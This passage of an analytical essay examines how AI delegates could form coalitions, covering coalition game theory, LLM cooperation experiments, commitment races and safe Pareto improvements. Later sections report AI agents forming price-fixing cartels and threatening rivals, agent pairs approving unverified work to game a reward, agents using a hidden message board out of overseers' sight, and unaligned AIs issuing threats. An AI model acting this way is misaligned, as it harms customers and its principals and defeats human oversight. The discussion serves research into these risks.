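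A clause that requires 18 signatures would secure 90% of the gain and be much less likely to fail than one that requires all 20. Suppose each principal has an independent 1% chance of failing to sign because of absence, error or stubbornness. All 20 would sign only 82% of the time, but at least 18 would sign 99.9% of the time. The others could also replace a principal who demanded too much, as long as enough willing ones remained.

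Models of treaties can produce much smaller coalitions. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) analyses a case where countries can leave freely and finds that a lasting coalition can consist of two vulnerable countries but never more. Partial cooperation can also hurt the countries that cooperate. In an example from *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026), two of three players coordinate their contributions to a public good, and the other player responds by cutting its own contribution by a third. The three gain in total, but the two who cooperated end up worse off than before.

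### Rival groups

Members can also leave together and form a rival group. Economists say a division of the gains is in the "core" if no group could make all its members better off by acting on its own. Sometimes no such division exists.

Suppose principals A, B and C have 45 units to divide, and any two of them can impose a division by majority vote. If each gets 15, A and B can outvote C and take 22.5 each. C can then offer B 25 and keep 20, and A can respond by offering C 22 and keeping 23. These counteroffers could continue forever. A division that no pair could upset would have to give every pair at least 45, so the totals for the three pairs would add up to at least 135. Each principal belongs to two pairs, so this sum counts every share twice, and the principals would need at least 67.5 units. They have only 45.

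Bargaining may still succeed when the core is empty. Some economists thought an empty core disproved the Coase theorem, but Coase replied that making no prediction is different from predicting failure, and Ellingsen and Paltseva agree. If A and B sign a binding contract immediately, C's better offer to B comes too late. C then gets nothing, so it has good reason to look for partners outside the coalition. Requiring all three signatures would protect C, but it would also let each principal hold out for more.

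Heitzig studied what happens when players can keep making and cancelling binding agreements, and groups can join larger agreements as blocs. Once an agreement covers everyone, it lasts. The players are sure to reach such an agreement if there are only three of them, or if each player prefers every agreement that includes everyone to every smaller arrangement. Heitzig could not establish whether, in other cases, they could form and dissolve smaller groups forever.

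These results depend on a rule that cancelling an agreement ends it for all its members. Heitzig did not analyse what happens if one member leaves while the rest carry on, which is how the third principal could get 60 units. The model also lets members compensate each other with payments of any size. Without such payments, a merger that helps the group may hurt one member, who will then veto it.

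### What AI delegates could change

AI delegates could make it much easier to assemble a coalition. Twenty principals can form more than a million groups, far too many for people to consider. Each delegate could tell the others its principal's condition for signing, such as that 17 others sign, and software could find a group in which every member's condition is met. This would keep willing members from missing a deal because they did not know about each other.

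The same tools would make it easier to find profitable splinter groups, and a principal would still have an incentive to stay out and wait for 18 others to sign. Delegates could also make refusals more credible. A person who vows to ignore all offers may give in, but partners could use attestation to check that a delegate's software blocks offers until a certain date.

Heitzig points out that a party loses less by holding out when negotiation is faster. If talks resume only next year, refusing an offer means losing a year of gains, but if delegates reply within seconds, it means losing almost nothing. Each refusal also does less harm to the coalition, so faster talks would hurt it only if they led to so many refusals that agreement took longer overall.

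For AI agents, Heitzig recommends dividing the long-term gains from an agreement instead of the immediate ones, and using escrow or bonds to make leaving harder. Both measures could help keep a coalition together after its members join. But in Heitzig's model nobody makes mistakes, has private information or faces changing circumstances, so nobody regrets an agreement that is hard to leave.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

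Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six language models on four games, one of which is the three-principal project with every payoff divided by 30. The researchers told the models to maximise their own points. They then compared several arrangements that might help the models cooperate. In some, the models themselves proposed contracts or rules for a mediator and voted on the proposals. The mediator acted for any player that delegated its decision. These were the average results across the four games:

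| Arrangement | Share of the gain from full cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Changing partners, with information about their past behaviour | 23% to 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partners | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported that models trained to reason become free riders. Tewolde and colleagues later found that newer models without such reasoning usually defected too. Contracts worked well in the three-principal game, where 94% of proposed contracts made investing at least as good for each player as keeping its money, whatever the others did. Rejecting the contract and all defecting remained an equilibrium, but players usually accepted the contract. In simulations where higher-earning models became more common, contracts, mediators and repeated games all brought cooperation close to 100%.

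Larger groups did much worse when they had no such help. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three small commercial models to write strategies for 20-round games, with instructions to favour either the group or themselves. The players could not communicate or make contracts, and they saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users who earned more. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best, the groups eventually scored:

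| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

The collective risk game resembles the problem of stopping a dangerous minority. Each player keeps one unit or contributes it to preventing a disaster, and everyone receives two units if at least half contribute. If exactly half contribute, nobody gains by changing their choice, since a contributor who kept their unit instead would end with one unit rather than two. But nobody gains by being the only contributor. A group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24%, so the 23% in the table means these groups almost completely failed to prevent the disaster.

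Willis and colleagues think small groups did better partly because some happened to consist entirely of cooperative agents, whose high earnings encouraged others to copy them. In the public good game, agents in larger groups also had a weaker incentive to contribute. A contributor got back half of what it put in in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64, just as each principal's return fell when the common project grew from three members to 20. So the results don't show that language models are worse at cooperating in large groups when the incentives stay the same.

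Agents that can choose their partners may form more stable groups. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tested this in 2,400 episodes with three kinds of language model and found that a special prompting method made the groups significantly more stable. Stable groups can still be rivals, and a coalition that wants to stop an unaligned AI may need several of them to contribute.

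## Threats, collusion and use of the same tools by unaligned AIs

An unaligned AI could also use attestation and binding contracts, for instance to prove that it will carry out a threat. Companies could use them to fix prices, and delegates could use them to make deals without their principals' knowledge.

### Threats that a majority cannot copy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano describes a problem called value-sensitive bargaining, in which the outcome depends on what the parties want as well as what they own. Suppose 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the 99% cannot copy this strategy.

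Suppose the world is worth 100 units, and a minority that holds 1 threatens to destroy everything unless its share is raised to 50. If the majority refuses, the minority loses only 1 unit, so the threat is worth making if the majority is more than 2% likely to give in. If the majority made the same threat to get the last unit, it would risk 99 units to gain 1, so it would have to be more than 99% sure of success.

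Taylor's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes the players divide a fixed total. Christiano has no strong view on how serious the problem is but could imagine it being a big deal. Humans are also easier to threaten in some ways, because an AI that only wants paperclips could release an engineered plague without harming anything it values. But machines depend on complex infrastructure, which gives humans something to threaten in return.

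Reckless agents have a similar advantage. Suppose a risky technology adds 2 units to its user's holdings but has a 5% chance of destroying everything. An AI with 1 unit would expect to end up with 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 units if it used the technology. Humans with 99 units would expect to end up with 0.95 × 101, or about 96, so they would refuse. The AI gains even if it wants the world to survive, because most of what could be lost belongs to the humans. An AI that doesn't care about survival would accept far worse odds.

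Christiano thinks recklessness probably isn't a big deal, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. Dai replied that some people want to end all life, for example to eliminate suffering, and could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that such people have an advantage.

The majority could announce in advance that it will never give in to threats. A minority that values its own unit and believes the announcement then has nothing to gain from a threat. But the minority can avoid this outcome by committing to the threat before the majority makes its announcement.

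### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what happens when both sides want to commit first. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with the first driver's listed first:

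| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the first driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the second gets 1 by swerving or −9 by going straight, so the second swerves and the first gets 5. Now suppose each driver must decide whether to throw out the wheel before seeing what the other does, and that both will swerve if neither throws it out. If the other driver throws out the wheel with probability *q*, the average payoff is 5 − 14*q* for throwing it out too and 3 − 2*q* for waiting. Throwing it out is therefore better whenever *q* is below one-sixth. If each driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will do it, both will throw out their wheels and crash.

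The race also rewards parties for committing before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve early on, to protect themselves from aggression, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Years later they meet, discover the difference and fight an all-out war.

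One objection is that an advanced AI would foresee this. Kokotajlo answers that the AI might have to commit while it is still fairly ignorant, since waiting to learn more gives others time to commit first. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats, but people also find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo tells of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She was lucky that she could not make the threat binding. An AI might be able to bind itself by changing its own code.

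Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid the race by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

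Being able to inspect each other does not reliably help either. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency lets agents verify cooperative commitments but also makes aggressive ones more credible, and so more attractive. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verification takes time, both may do this before either can see what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw a demand that conflicts with the other's, but an opponent who knew this would demand more.

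Another proposal is a compulsory delay before commitments become binding, which would let each party withdraw its own after seeing the others'. This could start new races over the final decision, and it would restrain only parties that accept the rule.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Safe Pareto improvements, which can make failed talks less harmful, are changes to a game that leave every party at least as well off as before, however the game would have been played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example about two countries and a desert with oil.

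Each country appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. If only one country sends an army, it can invade the other, which is worth 5 to the invader and −5 to the other country. Each delegate will therefore choose to send an army. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each country.

The countries cannot predict what their delegates will do, but they can give them new instructions. Neither delegate may raise an army, and both must treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war:

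| What the delegates do | Value with armies | Value the delegates must use without armies | Real value without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes for either country. The countries do not have to agree on what division is fair or how likely war was.

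The false value in the first row is essential. If the delegates used the real values, each would always demand the desert, because that would yield 1 unit more whatever the other did. Both countries would then get 1, so a country that expected 2 under the old instructions would reject this change.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the opponent does, and that delegates play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail if a delegate knew that the clash was harmless and acted on that knowledge.

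### What the countries must be able to see

Each country also has to see the other's instructions and know that they bind the delegate. Each country's instructions must apply only if the other gives matching ones. Otherwise, a country that secretly kept its army could gain 5 at the other's expense. Attestation might show which instructions a delegate received, but it is much harder to rule out a hidden army, which is like a second, unverified delegate.

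In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) reduce the need for inspection with promises that others can check by watching what the players do. In one version, the players promise which real actions will follow from each result of a practice game, then announce their moves in that game, which has no effect of its own. Partners can notice a broken promise without reading a delegate's code, but they may notice it too late, so they still need some way to deter it.

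In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add payments. The two drivers in the game of chicken could write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and promise not to crash, whatever they write. If both write "dare", they pay a total of 24 units to an outsider who bought this right beforehand. This leaves them as badly off as a crash would, so they have no reason to write anything other than what they would have done on the road. But the outsider receives the value that a crash would have destroyed.

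If the outsider thinks each driver has a one-in-six chance of daring, the right to collect 24 units when both dare is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit. The drivers can split that price and keep it whatever happens. But they must be able to pay the 24 units if both dare, and nobody could make a payment large enough to substitute for the end of the world.

The parties may also have to choose among many possible improvements. In tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements more common and more valuable, but they also tended to make this choice a harder bargaining problem.

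### Does a softer clash invite more threats?

Safe Pareto improvements, such as surrogate goals, do little to stop extortion. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a surrogate goal as something harmless that an agent starts to care about so that others will threaten that instead of what really matters. For example, a delegate could respond to a threat to delete a worthless file as it would to a threat against a city. If the file were the easier target, an extortioner would choose it, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. But a delegate that gave in would still hand over about as much. In Christiano's example, a surrogate goal might keep the world from being destroyed, but it wouldn't keep the majority from losing its half.

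DiGiovanni and colleagues study a related method called renegotiation. Each program makes its usual demand. If the demands clash, each program proposes a less destructive outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands 50% of the influence over a successor's values and another demands 80%. The clash would normally set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, the AIs still fight for control but don't use the device.

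Parties that expect a milder conflict may make bigger demands. Their opponents, foreseeing this, may refuse to take part unless the demands do not increase. It is still unclear how to guarantee that. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

Developers could also rule out these methods by accident. A company might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval, which is a sensible protection against misalignment. But if a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans.

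### Collusion between members

Price-fixing has the same structure as the common project, except that customers pay for the companies' cooperation. Each company is tempted to undercut the others secretly, and a large enough fine for doing so would remove the temptation. One reason cartels fall apart is that courts won't collect a fine for breaking an illegal agreement, but a smart contract would.

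Confidential tools could also help people seize power. Someone who wants to join a coup takes a great risk by asking others, but software could privately collect each person's condition for taking part and reveal the group only when enough people were willing. The designers of the AI auditor and mediator described earlier recognise these dangers and want "defense-favoured" tools, which help people protect themselves more than they help people do harm. They are not yet sure which versions would be beneficial overall, but they expect some to be, partly because the rest of society could use them to organise against cartels and coups.

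AI agents sometimes collude on prices without special tools. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey that draws mostly on simulated markets, describes an auction in which AI sellers colluded much more when they could send each other messages. Pressure from an authority figure also increased collusion, and regulatory oversight reduced it. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), all three leading models tested kept prices above the competitive level in a market with three sellers.

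More capable models do not necessarily collude less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of a business simulation, compared with four of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also interacted with other agents much more, which may explain part of the difference.

Training can unintentionally encourage threats and collusion. Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), reports that Claude began to form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in one simulation after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic thought that training on business tasks had also contributed. When it left out such training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared from that simulation, though the four cartels at Andon Labs suggest that it persisted elsewhere. Principals want delegates that others cannot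 exploit, but training for this may make the delegates exploitative.

### Delegates that collude against their principals

Delegates could also cooperate at their own principals' expense, as the two AIs that designed Consensus-1 did. This is mainly a danger if the delegates are misaligned, but even agents without long-term plans of their own can collude when their training or task rewards it.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of AI agents that were supposed to check each other's work. The agents had a rule they could not satisfy and a reward that favoured approval, so they learned to approve work without verifying it. They often continued after Cahyono told them the reward had stopped. Replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion, but the remaining agent still approved unverified work. If the reward was still in place, the newcomer was drawn into colluding too.

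Erasing the agents' memories ended the collusion in every case, and so did repairing the fault that had made the rule impossible to satisfy. After the repair, the agents rejected faulty work as reliably as new agents did. This suggests that principals can sometimes stop collusion by fixing its cause. However, they have to find the cause first, and a delegate with hidden aims might not respond to the repair.

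Agents can also find ways to communicate that nobody intended. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently on cybersecurity tests set up a hidden message board and took part in an attack on another company. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were continuing. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring systems for these tests, so similar behaviour might be easier to catch in normal use.

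Delegates need to communicate to negotiate, so a coalition cannot prevent collusion by banning communication. It could require them to use channels that every principal can inspect. Even then, agents can reach collusive prices through public signals without exchanging any messages, according to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's research.

### Many delegates built on one model

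Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) also found that agents built on the same model behave very similarly and make many of the same decisions. If a model handles a certain kind of conflict badly, or quietly favours one side, every delegate and mediator built on it may do the same. An opponent that found a message that misleads one delegate could try it on all the others.

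Similarity also weakens the protection principals get from keeping separate delegates. The earlier 0.1% chance that all three delegates are misaligned holds only if their failures are independent. If they share a model, the chance could be close to the 10% for a single delegate. Anderson adds that bad behaviour can spread from agent to agent, or arise in many agents at once because they all read the same misleading material. Anderson therefore recommends that the AI monitoring a group of agents be a different model from them, ideally from a different family.

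Using different models may make collusion harder as well. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports pricing experiments in which pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices above the competitive level, and differences between the agents weakened the collusion. But a difference in model size could strengthen it, because the smaller model sometimes followed the larger one's lead. Using different models would also bring back the problem of unequal delegates.

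### Do the tools favour the majority?

The case for optimism is that a law-abiding majority can use these tools openly. It can publish its agreements, invite inspectors and ask courts to settle disputes that the software cannot. A cartel or a hidden AI can't get most of this help, and any agreement it signs is evidence against it if a member reveals it.

The majority can also exclude those who refuse to be checked. Suppose the owners of most data centres agree to rent computing power only to AIs that have passed an inspection. An unaligned AI then has to submit to the inspection, deceive the inspectors or make do with less computing power.

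Unaligned AIs may also need the tools less than humans do. If Dai is right that AIs could coordinate easily by merging their values, they would gain little from better contracts, while humans, who cannot merge, would gain a lot. Withholding the tools would then mainly hurt humans. This argument is weaker if merging is as hard for AIs as Paulson expects.

Exclusion works only against a party that needs something from the majority. An AI that already controls enough computers and a dangerous weapon can still threaten the majority from outside, and better commitment devices would make that threat more believable. Exclusion is also a public good. A data centre that secretly serves the excluded AI can charge it a high price, so data centre owners would need inspections and fines to enforce the exclusion.

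The argument also assumes that the law restrains the most powerful members. A government that uses confidential tools to take control of its own courts can make its actions legal. The tools' designers therefore suggest distributing some of them widely, so that no small group has exclusive access, and keeping enough records for people to search for abuse. Those records would help expose a coup, but they would also reveal some secrets that honest parties had hoped to protect.
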